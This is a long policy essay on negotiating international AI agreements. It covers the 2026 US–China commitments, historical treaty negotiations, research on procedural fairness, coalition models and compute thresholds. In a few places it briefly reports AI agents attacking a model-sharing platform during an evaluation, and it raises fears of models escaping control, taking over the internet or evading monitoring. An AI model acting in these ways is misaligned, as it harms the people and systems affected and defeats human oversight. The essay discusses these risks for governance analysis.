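None of the 2026 commitments is a binding agreement. The September texts are parallel announcements, and nothing in them suggests that the governments intended to create legal obligations. The 2014 climate announcement was not binding either, but negotiators later used wording from it in a treaty. The AI texts contain much less that negotiators could reuse, because they commit the two governments to exchange views but do not cover what AI developers may do.

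They also contain no means of verification. An exchange of testing methods needs none, because each government can judge for itself whether the other's method is useful. But the presidents' understanding on human involvement would be almost impossible to check from outside. A missile looks the same on radar whether a machine or an officer launched it, and an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved. In 1963 the superpowers limited their test ban to explosions that each could detect from its own territory, whereas Trump and Xi appear to have started with a promise that neither can verify.

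The promise could still influence behaviour. Both armies would have an official reason to keep people in the decision, and an officer or engineer who objected to a fully automatic system could cite the promise. Neither side has much to gain from a machine starting a war by accident. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar point in CCTV News, saying that no country wants AI to take over, and comparing this to the shared interest in avoiding nuclear war during the 1950s.

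Governments outside the talks have lost little so far, because nothing in the texts binds them. They lack information more than influence; for example, neither the US nor China has promised to warn a third country if a model developed in either of them escaped control and threatened it. Other states would have a stronger complaint if the US and China began to agree on limits for AI systems that everyone uses.

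### Miami, mid-December

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit that Trump will host at his golf club in Doral, near Miami. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce at the summit. The truce, extended in September, lasts only until January. Officials had said before the Shenzhen meeting that they would not announce trade deals there, and Bessent gave no specific results afterwards.

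Neither government has announced a decision on AI for the Miami summit. The presidents could still publish the Shenzhen understanding in both languages there, which would at least settle whether it covers all military decisions or only major operations. Bessent said he was approaching the summit with "a very realistic point of view". If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue will also lose the regular trade consultations at which it began.

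## What the cases and the statistics show

The table groups the negotiations by who chose the governments at the meeting that settled the hardest terms. A dash means the talks produced no agreement that governments could join.

| Negotiation | Who chose the group | Governments in the decisive room | How the text reached the rest | Legal result | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Participants | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Open for signature, no changes | Treaty, in force in two months | China, France |
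| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966–68 | Participants | United States and Soviet Union, for the central articles | Geneva committee, then General Assembly; others added terms | Treaty, in force 1970 | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Complete test ban, 1994–96 | Participants | Five nuclear powers on scope; United States and China on inspections | Chair's text to the Conference on Disarmament, then a General Assembly vote | Treaty, not in force | India, North Korea, Pakistan; United States and China have not ratified |
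| WTO, Yaoundé, 2026 | Participants | United States and Brazil | No agreed text | Nothing on reform or digital duties | – |
| US–China AI talks, 2026 | Participants | Two | Separate public summaries | Political commitments | All others, uninvited |
| WTO, Seattle, 1999 | Chair | Restricted meetings, few developing countries | Drafts with no time for line-by-line reading | None | – |
| WTO, Geneva, July 2008 | Director-General | Seven | Talks collapsed first | None | – |
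| Copenhagen, 2009 | Host | About 28, then five | One hour to read | Political accord, not adopted | Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela and others objected |
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Hosts | Selected governments | Offered for endorsement | Political commitments | United States and Britain in 2025 |
| WTO fisheries talks, 2022 | Unclear | Major members | Adopted by the full conference | Treaty, in force 2025 | Members yet to accept it |
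| Antalya, 2026 | Unclear | Presidency, then a group including the EU and Panama | New text on the last day | Main pact refused; 36 other agreements | – |
| WTO, Doha, 2001 | Chair, partly through coalitions | 23, mostly developing countries | Facilitators reported to open meetings | Declarations launching new talks | None |
| Cartagena, 1999 | Coalitions, after the chair's groups failed | Ten spokespeople | Others watched | None | – |
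| Montreal, 2000 | Coalitions | Five coalitions | Others watched and joined contact groups | Treaty, in force 2003 | United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile |
| Paris, 2015 | Negotiating groups | Ministers and heads of groups | Reports to an open committee | Treaty, in force 2016 | United States, which joined and left twice |
| Cancún, 2010 | Open to any party | Consultations led by ministers | President's text on the last day | Conference decisions | Bolivia objected |
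| Landmines, 1996–97 | Open to supporters of a ban | About a dozen organisers | Open meetings, then a conference that could vote | Treaty, in force 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions, 2007–08 | Open to interested governments | 46 at first, 107 at adoption | All took part | Treaty, in force | The same five |
| WTO e-commerce group | Open to any member | 66 | Others blocked its entry into the rulebook | Treaty, not in force | About 100 members, including the United States and India |
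| Council of Europe AI convention, 2022–24 | Open to potential parties | Up to 57 states and the EU | Plenaries before and after each session | Treaty, not in force | China, India and all African countries, absent |
| UN AI Dialogue mandate, 2025 | Open to all | 193 | Eight readings | Non-binding resolution | None at adoption |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Open to any party | Closed consultations and night sessions | Adopted the same night | Mandate for further talks | – |

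### Patterns across the cases

Ten of these negotiations produced a treaty, and in most of them a few governments settled the main terms. But small groups were also responsible for most of the failures, so group size does not explain why some negotiations succeeded and others failed. How the group formed and the rules for adopting its text explain more.

Under consensus, groups that a chair or host had picked did badly. The wider membership rejected the results in Seattle and Copenhagen, and in July 2008 the seven participants could not agree among themselves. The better results came from groups whose members the coalitions had chosen, as in Montreal and Paris, or from meetings that anyone could enter, as in Cancún. Such groups could still fail, as the ten spokespeople in Cartagena did.

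In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union were able to negotiate the Partial Test Ban Treaty among themselves because it needed no other government's consent. Where everyone must agree, governments excluded from the negotiations can block the text when it comes up for adoption. Otherwise they can only refuse to join afterwards, as China and France did.

But several of the most important holdouts had taken part in the talks. India helped negotiate both nuclear treaties drafted in Geneva, and the United States took part in the talks on the biosafety protocol and the landmine ban. These governments wanted to keep something that the treaty would have restricted, and a fairer process would probably not have changed their minds. Wide participation does more to get a text adopted than to bring in the states it would restrict most.

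Other governments also gained more when they received the text early enough to change it. They received the superpowers' draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in time, but not the Copenhagen Accord.

These cases are all well known, and people tend to remember a conference because it collapsed or unexpectedly succeeded. A better test would score many negotiations in the same way, including obscure ones. Cecilia Albin of Uppsala University and Daniel Druckman of George Mason University have done this in three studies. Their conference paper *Justice and Effectiveness in International Negotiations* brings together more than 60 cases from the environment, arms control and trade.

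### How the researchers scored fairness

Albin and Druckman divide procedural justice into four principles. Fair representation means full or balanced representation of the parties and interests an agreement would affect. Fair treatment means that the parties get a hearing and the organisers run the talks impartially. Voluntary agreement means that nobody forces the parties to accept the result, and transparency means that they can follow how the others reach decisions.

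These studies measure a negotiation's effectiveness in five equally weighted ways: how many issues it resolves, how quickly it finishes, how much support it wins, how comprehensive the agreement is, and whether the agreement benefits all sides or gives one side gains at another's expense.

In the environmental study, two coders, an expert on environmental negotiations and a graduate student, worked mainly from books and journal articles about each case. For some cases they also used participants' recollections. Neither coder knew the hypotheses. They judged whether each principle of justice had a positive, mixed or negative influence on the talks, and whether that influence was highly significant, important or marginal. They combined the two judgments into a score from 0 (highly significant negative influence) to 3 (highly significant positive influence), in half-point steps.

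The coders scored effectiveness separately, on a scale from 0 to 20, sometimes before scoring justice and sometimes after. They also recorded how confident they were, and the researchers gave doubtful scores as little as half the normal weight. The coders agreed on 78 to 86 per cent of their judgements about justice. Albin and Druckman settled any differences that the coders could not resolve through discussion.

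### What the three studies found

The environmental sample contained ten talks among two to four parties and ten with at least 20 parties. The earliest ended in 1911 and the latest was the Copenhagen conference. In the ten large talks, procedural justice and effectiveness had a correlation of .81, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about two thirds.

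The fairer large talks resolved more issues (correlation .85), produced more comprehensive agreements (.75) and won wider support (.61). Fairness was less closely linked to speed. Fair representation was the strongest of the four principles, with a correlation of .79. Voluntary agreement came second at .56, which could be due to chance in so small a sample. Transparency mattered less than representation, and talks that scored well on one did not reliably score well on the other, although Monheim's book treats the two as going together. Druckman and Wagner (2016), in *Justice and Fairness in Negotiation*, conclude that organisers of large conferences can use such findings to decide where to concentrate their efforts, but leave open whether the findings apply outside environmental talks.

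In the ten small talks, procedural justice had no significant simple correlation with effectiveness. When Albin and Druckman controlled for distributive justice (the use of principles such as equality or need to divide benefits and burdens), the partial correlation was −.67, so fairer procedures went with less effective talks. They suggest that equal procedures may fit badly when a polluting state negotiates with a weaker neighbour that suffers the pollution, but concede that this result is harder to explain than the one for large talks.

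Their two earlier studies gave different patterns.

| Subject | Small or bilateral talks | Large or multilateral talks |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Ten cases: no simple link; negative after allowing for distributive justice | Ten cases: strong link |
| Trade | Twelve cases: strong link | Ten cases: strong link |
| Arms control | Ten cases: strong link, largely due to half of them | Ten cases: no strong link |

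The trade study, *Procedures matter* (Albin and Druckman 2014), also found that distributive justice made a difference only when negotiators followed fair procedures. In the environmental talks, the two kinds of justice had separate effects. In the large arms control talks covered by *Bargaining over Weapons* (2014), distributive justice was associated with more substantial agreements, and procedural justice did not have a strong effect.

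The studies therefore support the claim that fairer procedures produce better agreements in large talks on trade and the environment, but they do not support it as a general rule. Large arms control talks may differ because many already work by consensus, which gives each member the same veto and leaves less variation in formal rights to measure. A fair hearing also does little to change what a military power believes its security requires, as India showed in 1996 and Russia in November 2026.

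### How far to trust the numbers

With only ten cases, a correlation of .81 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .37 to .95, by the usual approximation. For the −.67 from the small talks, the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about −.92. The ranges for the separate principles overlap, so representation's lead over the others is uncertain too. Albin and Druckman also calculated correlations for each component of effectiveness, and with so many figures some will look strong by chance.

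The coders did not know the hypotheses, but they almost certainly knew how each negotiation had ended. Historians who write about a famous failure look for what went wrong, and bad procedure is easy to find. Monheim's interviews for *The ‘power of process’* have the same weakness. Albin and Druckman present their environmental results as support for his conclusions, but both studies include Copenhagen, so they are not fully independent.

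A correlation also doesn't show which factor caused the other. One of the highest scorers was the convention requiring governments to give early warning of a nuclear accident, negotiated in July and August 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency prepared a draft and supplied experts, and the chairs of three working groups made sure everyone could take part. But governments badly wanted such a treaty so soon after the Chernobyl disaster, and it required little of them beyond a warning. Organisers can easily be fair when nobody wants to obstruct the talks, so the ease of the subject may have produced both the fair process and the quick agreement.

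Experiments can deal with some of these problems. *Justice and Negotiation* (Druckman and Wagner, 2016), a research review, describes one in which pairs of people played lawyers for a homeowner and a contractor in a dispute over a swimming pool. The fairer the participants thought the process was, the more willing they were to accept the deal. In a second version, where both sides could gain, pairs with a fairer process disclosed more and reached better joint results. But the participants in the first version rated the fairness themselves, and people who are getting on well may judge everything more kindly. Results from pairs of people also may not apply to negotiations among 190 governments.

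Wagner and Druckman (2010), in *Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes*, coded eleven negotiations between 1938 and 1955 from declassified American cables and memos written at the time. Fair procedures, joint problem-solving and mutually beneficial results tended to occur together. These records avoid much of the hindsight in later books, but they give only the American side, and most of the talks had two to five parties.

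The order of causes is also hard to establish. In 2010 Wagner and Druckman reported that procedural justice helped explain why problem-solving led to longer-lasting agreements. In their 2012 article on eleven historical cases, they reported instead that problem-solving explained how procedural justice led to better results, and they found no relationship between these factors and how long agreements lasted.

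The three studies by Albin and Druckman also cover only the talks. Their index would not lower a treaty's score for failing to enter into force, as the complete test ban has, or for losing members later. Lynn Wagner argues in IISD's *What Makes a Successful Environmental Negotiation Possible?* that governments need to feel fairly represented and treated to be ready to carry out the result at home. Her claim is plausible, and she had attended UN environmental talks for 29 years, but these scores cannot be used to test it.

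In *After reform* (2021), Vegard Tørstad coded 9,546 statements that governments made before and after three reforms to measure how they viewed the institutions' procedures. Wider participation in the climate talks and more impartial handling of trade disputes made governments see those institutions as more legitimate, even after Tørstad allowed for the results they produced. Greater transparency in the UN Security Council made governments see it as less legitimate. Tørstad found that the first two reforms improved the views of economically weaker states, whereas the transparency reform improved those of stronger ones. This fits the finding in the environmental talks that being represented matters more than being able to watch. However, legitimacy is not the same as effectiveness, since governments may respect a process that produces nothing.

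### Depledge's warning

Joanna Depledge argues in *The Organization of Global Negotiations* (2005), a study of the climate talks, that "excessive concern with procedural equity/transparency" can put agreement at risk. Equal participation and openness give powerful governments fewer chances to influence the result, and in frustration they may drag out or undermine the talks. Small countries can also use the rules to delay a text they dislike. Depledge concludes that organisers must balance equality against efficiency.

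Albin and Druckman tested Depledge's warning against their own expectation that fairness helps. Among the large environmental talks, the fairer ones were more effective and no slower, which contradicts the warning. Only the small talks supported it, although Depledge was writing about negotiations among more than 180 countries.

But Depledge's argument was about too much openness, and a correlation, which measures a straight-line trend, can be strong even if the benefits of openness level off or reverse at high levels. The largest forums in the sample, on climate change and the law of the sea, had the lowest scores for both fairness and effectiveness. Albin and Druckman suggest that strict equality in such large conferences might give conflicting interests too much room. The scores could also mean that large conferences find it hard to be fair and are less effective as a result, and ten cases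 are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Recent cases don't decide it either. In Antalya, wide consultation produced a long text that the plenary refused. In Cancún and Paris, delegates also had many chances to contribute, but the presidents then wrote a compromise themselves and most delegates let them. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, explain this by arguing that negotiators give up some control and let a chair mediate when they trust the chair to be competent and to act in good faith and in everyone's interest. If so, openness early in the talks can make a less open final stage acceptable, and Depledge's two aims conflict less than they seem to.

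Trust in the chair cannot fully explain why talks succeed. In Global Policy, Depledge points to the climate talks that failed in The Hague in 2000 and succeeded in Bonn in 2001. Jan Pronk, a Dutch minister, chaired both, so the success in Bonn probably owed more to groundwork laid in The Hague than to trust in him. Depledge also makes this argument about Cancún.

### Does a coalition's seat count as representation?

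Representation had the strongest link with effectiveness. Albin and Druckman's definition requires "full or balanced" representation, so a government does not have to be at the table if someone there speaks for its interests. A small group of coalition spokespeople, like the one at the hexagonal table in Vienna, can meet that definition. The correlation of .79 does not show that such a group works as well as full attendance, because the study gave each negotiation one score for representation and did not compare the two formats.

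Even when every state attends, small delegations often cannot cover all the meetings. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, the host, Azerbaijan, registered 1,130 participants, while Nicaragua had a delegation of two, according to *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*. A spokesperson whom Nicaragua helped to choose might serve it better than the right to attend meetings to which it has nobody to send.

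Who chooses a group's spokesperson matters a great deal. In Copenhagen, Denmark invited Lesotho and Grenada to the leaders' meeting, and other members of the groups they chaired rejected the result. In Paris, the groups chose their own spokespeople, and a negotiator told Tørstad that "a small room was always big enough" for people to feel included.

Druckman and Wagner's review suggests that a small coalition can also make up for negotiating in secret by submitting its proposal to all the parties for approval. The decision can then still be voluntary, but only if governments are realistically able to refuse. In the talks of 1988 and 1989 on the Basel Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, many countries had no seat on the sub-committees, but any UN member could take part and the parties adopted the text by consensus. Industrialised countries still dominated, and many others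 accepted a vague agreement because they had no better alternative. Albin and Druckman think this may have been "false justice", in which fair-looking procedures help one side get the terms it wants.

A coalition's seat is therefore a reasonable substitute for a government's own if the members choose their spokesperson, see the text in time to change it, and agree on a position. The Like-Minded Group had a common position in Montreal, but the Group of 77 and China lacked one on fossil fuels.

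## How a frontier AI agreement could be brokered

Governments have not begun negotiating binding limits on frontier AI, but researchers have worked out what an agreement might contain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and outlines a "conditional" treaty. Governments would set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Above it, AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would examine the model during development, and accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

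A frontier AI agreement could begin between the United States and China, with other states joining later. It could also begin among the states that have AI laboratories and chip industries, or as a framework convention negotiated by all governments.

### A US–China text that others join

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States and China have to lay the foundation. Some precautions, such as better security at biological laboratories, must eventually apply everywhere. The talks between the two countries would cover only extreme risks and begin with how to test models for them. Singer thinks this is more realistic than in 2024 because Chinese researchers now take those risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder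 Jack Clark said the results were similar to Anthropic's.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, agree about the subject but would put off any bargaining. Technical experts from the US and Chinese governments would meet regularly to compare tests and safeguards, and neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. They reject a binding treaty, or even shared norms, as the goal, and would postpone limits on model releases until the two sides trust each other more. Other American analysts are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyberattacks and model theft.

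A regular exchange suits the present lack of trust because neither side promises anything it could secretly break. But it is not enough when caution puts one side at a disadvantage. If a safety test delays a model by three months, a laboratory that runs the test falls three months behind a rival that skips it, and only a mutual commitment can remove that disadvantage. The exchange could still prepare the two sides for bargaining, much as five years of talks in Geneva showed the superpowers where they disagreed about nuclear tests.

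The two governments would need technical experts at the talks as well as officials with authority over chips and security. Their first text would probably be another political commitment. A limit on training AI models would be a new legal duty, so an American president would need the Senate's consent or an act of Congress to accept it, whereas Obama accepted the Paris Agreement alone.

Verification is another obstacle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and check compliance by tracking chips. But in a Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to its training methods or its models' weights, the numbers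 that store what a model has learned. They also think the United States has no reason to accept international limits that it could impose at home.

A first agreement might therefore have to rely on what each government can observe from outside, as the 1963 test ban did. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to check an AI agreement, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and last, monitoring devices built into chips. Satellites can detect a large data centre by its heat, but not what its chips are computing. A cap on the size of data centres would therefore be easier to check than a rule about what happens inside them, though neither government has shown any interest in one.

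Few outsiders could quickly undermine a US–China agreement, because the two countries have most of the world's AI computing power. The easiest way to evade the agreement would be to rent chips in a third country's data centre. Governments hosting such centres would therefore have to join or cooperate, and they would want something in return, as non-nuclear states did in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. They might ask for access to models, help with security, or a promise that both powers would warn them of incidents.

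### A club of states with laboratories and chips

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that AI companies in democratic countries first agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where competition law or other rules stand in the way. Democratic governments would then seek whatever agreement with authoritarian ones they could verify. Anthropic argues elsewhere that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. With such a lead, they could slow down somewhat without China overtaking them.

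The club would need the United States, Britain and France, where several leading developers are based. It would also need the countries that make the hardware: the Netherlands for chipmaking machines, South Korea for memory, Japan for materials and equipment, and Taiwan for manufacturing. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not easily sign a treaty. The members could avoid this problem by passing matching national laws that require a licence for large training runs and control who may buy chips. Those laws would bind companies without a treaty having to enter into force first, but each parliament could repeal its own.

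Scholefield and colleagues describe a more formal version, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an International AI Organisation would certify governments that enforce common standards. To keep its certificate, a government would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The EU's AI Act similarly keeps products that break its rules out of the European market.

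The economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties helps to explain why trade restrictions might be necessary. No court can force a state to stay in a treaty, so Barrett asked when each member would do better by staying than by leaving. In an example with ten identical states, each chooses how much effort, *q*, to put into reducing a shared danger. In AI, effort could mean slower training or longer testing. Each unit of any state's effort gives every state a benefit *b*, and a state's own effort costs it *cq*²/2. A state acting alone stops at *b*/*c*, where one more unit would cost it more than the benefit it receives. The members of a coalition of *k* states count the benefit to all *k*, so each makes an effort of *kb*/*c*.

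Suppose four of ten states form a coalition. In units of *b*/*c*, each member makes an effort of 4 and each of the six outsiders an effort of 1, for a total of 22. A member's cost is 4²/2, or 8, so its net benefit is 14 in units of *b*²/*c*. If one member leaves, it cuts its effort to 1, and the other three cut theirs to 3 because they now count the benefit to only three states. Total effort falls to 16, but the leaver's cost falls to 0.5, so its net benefit rises to 15.5.

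| Members out of ten | Payoff to a member | Payoff if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

A state's gain from leaving a coalition of *k* states is (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2, regardless of the total number of states. This is positive for every coalition larger than three, so none of those is stable. A coalition of three achieves little. With ten states, it produces a total effort of 16, compared with 10 if none cooperate and 100 if all do.

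Trade measures can hold a larger coalition together. Suppose that each member withholds from outsiders something worth *t* to them, such as chips or access to its market. A state that leaves a coalition of *k* loses *t* from each of the other *k* − 1 members, so it will stay if *t* is at least (*k* − 3)/2. Four states will stay together if *t* is at least 0.5, and all ten will if it is at least 3.5. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member eventually joined. Restrictions also cost the members that impose them, so the threat works only if outsiders believe that members would carry it out. A study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had means of enforcement.

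AI differs from the model in several ways. States are far from identical, and two or three of them could cover most frontier development, which makes a small coalition much more useful than in Barrett's example. But a state outside an AI agreement also gains a lead over the members that slow down, which makes leaving more attractive. Each additional state's restraint may not add the same benefit either. If one uncontrolled system could cause a disaster everywhere, restraint by nine states would be worth much less while the tenth kept developing AI quickly. Each state would then have more reason to comply if it could see that all the others were complying, and inspections would matter more than penalties.

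Chips are the obvious thing for the club to withhold. In 2025, Tarun Chhabra testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Chhabra had helped lead the American delegation to the 2024 talks with China in Geneva.

But a penalty gives a state a reason to join only if joining would end it. Singer rejects any deal that eases chip controls in return for safety measures, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the controls out of the talks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls. Under these policies China would face the same restrictions inside an agreement as outside it, so in Barrett's model *t* would be zero. The analysts have good reason to keep the controls,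 because chips would be hard to take back if China later broke its promises. Chip access could therefore help to keep allies and smaller countries in a club, but Beijing would need some other reason to join.

China is therefore the outsider most able to wreck a club of democracies, because it could keep training models while the members slow down. The club could also fail from within, since its strongest member, the United States, rejects global governance of AI. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States wants little from other countries on AI and can make its own rules for American companies. Leicht also thinks that other governments know and care less about AI than the United States and China, the two powers they would want to restrain. The chip-producing countries have some leverage, but they depend on the United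 States for their security.

### A framework convention open to everyone

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas worry that a separate treaty for each AI problem would produce fragmented law. They prefer a framework convention with specific duties added in protocols. The duties can be precise where governments agree and the technology is well understood, and looser elsewhere. To keep the convention from remaining vague, they would list the expected protocols in the original text, with a timetable for negotiating them. They would also have an institution verify compliance from the start, and would offer countries market access and a share of AI's benefits for joining. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a similar convention with nine possible protocols.

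Every government would have a right to take part, though a smaller group would still have to settle the hardest terms. The coalition table used in the biosafety negotiations is a suitable model. Countries without AI laboratories could choose their own spokespeople, while the United States and China would probably each need a seat. This would meet much of the demand for representation. Representation was associated with better results in large talks on trade and the environment, but not in large arms control talks. The General Assembly would first have to grant a mandate to negotiate, which the UN's AI Dialogue lacks.

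The first binding duties would probably be to report serious incidents, share information and support the new institution. Limits on developers would come later and bind only the states that accepted the relevant protocol. Such limits can take years to follow. The climate convention dates from 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is also a framework convention and is not yet in force.

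If the talks ran by consensus, a single government could block the text, as Russia did in the weapons talks in November. If the General Assembly adopted the convention by vote, the countries with the laboratories could stay out, as the nuclear powers did with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A universal convention is therefore a poor way to impose the first limits on the two AI powers. It would be more useful for things those powers cannot do alone, such as helping other countries to detect stolen models or giving them a recognised right to information about incidents.

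Some researchers doubt that any treaty is feasible soon. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect governments to make non-binding promises in many overlapping organisations, which they think could lead to treaties later. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the US–China exchange grow into a non-regulatory network of specialised officials from many countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, connects some of these officials, but not China's. Such a network could do useful technical work for any kind of agreement, especially if the institutes accepted one another's test results. If they did not, each government would have to ask to examine foreign models itself.

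### Before or after a crisis

Leicht thinks that governments are very unlikely to agree on preventive rules before powerful AI arrives, partly because their view of AI keeps changing. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a minor subject and almost failed once AI became politically important, because national leaders took over the decisions and had little interest in the earlier compromises. A global treaty would take longer to negotiate and face more such changes. Development is also speeding up. Anthropic was building its systems about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis reported by AP (2026).

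Leicht's main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The arms race in warships continued for years after the First World War and ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht expects leaders to settle AI agreements in late-night meetings after particular shocks, and expects those agreements to be narrow, like the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. Leicht therefore wants experts to prepare short, separate proposals that leaders could adopt one at a time.

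The Chernobyl accident led to new rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter requirements for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly found that governments responded best to such crises when they could use existing institutions and monitoring systems. Their recommendations include draft treaties with red lines agreed in advance, crisis powers for the AI safety institutes, and procedures for shutting down a model.

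These examples show that a crisis can produce rules, but not that it usually does. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed. Agreements reached in a hurry may also require little, as the early-warning convention did after Chernobyl. Governments have sometimes acted before a crisis, as they did with blinding lasers, but giving up one unused weapon is much easier than slowing a major industry.

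Events in 2026 partly support Leicht. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and withheld the model from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the movement to restart US–China talks, which have so far led to a narrow channel for warnings but no treaty. In July, a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared in September that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He gives two reasons for wanting to slow development: the attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors.

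Waiting for a crisis is dangerous if the first serious one might be hard to reverse. But leaders are more likely to act after a shock, so it is practical to prepare draft texts and verification methods now. This preparation is inexpensive, and negotiators could use it for a deal between two powers, an agreement among a limited group of states, or a universal convention.

### Which systems would the agreement cover?

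Most proposals define their scope by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and governments can count chips more easily than they can judge software. The table gives the main thresholds. Its last column assumes a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed.

| Operations | Where the threshold appears | Chips needed for a 100-day training run |
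|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | One, for only 29 days |
| 10²³ | Treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge | About 30 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | About 290 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; the campaign group PauseAI | About 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order; a vetoed California bill | About 29,000 |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from American measures, and international proposals generally set a lower one. Recent evidence supports a lower threshold. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to better training methods. A treaty threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered these models.

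Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that reliance on the higher figure had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations. His figure and Kaplan's statement can both be true, since Kaplan's covers most Claude models and not necessarily the strongest.

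Lowering the threshold also makes cheating easier, because it is much simpler for a government to hide 2,900 chips than 29,000. Within a day of Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the online forum LessWrong, called it bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since a small, unmonitored group of chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10²⁶.

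Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so the parties need a quick way to change it. Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing it at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. Negotiators could put the threshold in an annex that a majority can change, much as two thirds of the Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten its limits for everyone. An amendment clause like those in the nuclear treaties, which give a few governments vetoes, would probably prevent such changes.

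Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested measuring models instead by their pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would adopt common limits and not pass each one until they had reached a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan objects that the score ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Limiting loss alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may bring its own safety problems.

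Anthropic would combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of the share of work on new systems that AI does. These measures track the danger more closely, but only people inside a company can take them, and current tests cannot certify that a model is safe. Chip counts are easier to check from abroad but are a weaker measure of risk. The conditional treaty handles this trade-off best because it uses compute only to decide which models to examine. A mistaken threshold would cause some unnecessary audits or leave some models unexamined, and governments could correct it. A treaty that used the threshold as the limit would depend entirely on getting the number right.

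### The companies' place in the talks

Companies cannot become parties to a treaty between states, so governments would have to bind them through national law. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Singer wants the US government to work closely with developers before and during talks with China, partly so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information. Singer also wants officials to keep the companies' own interests in mind.

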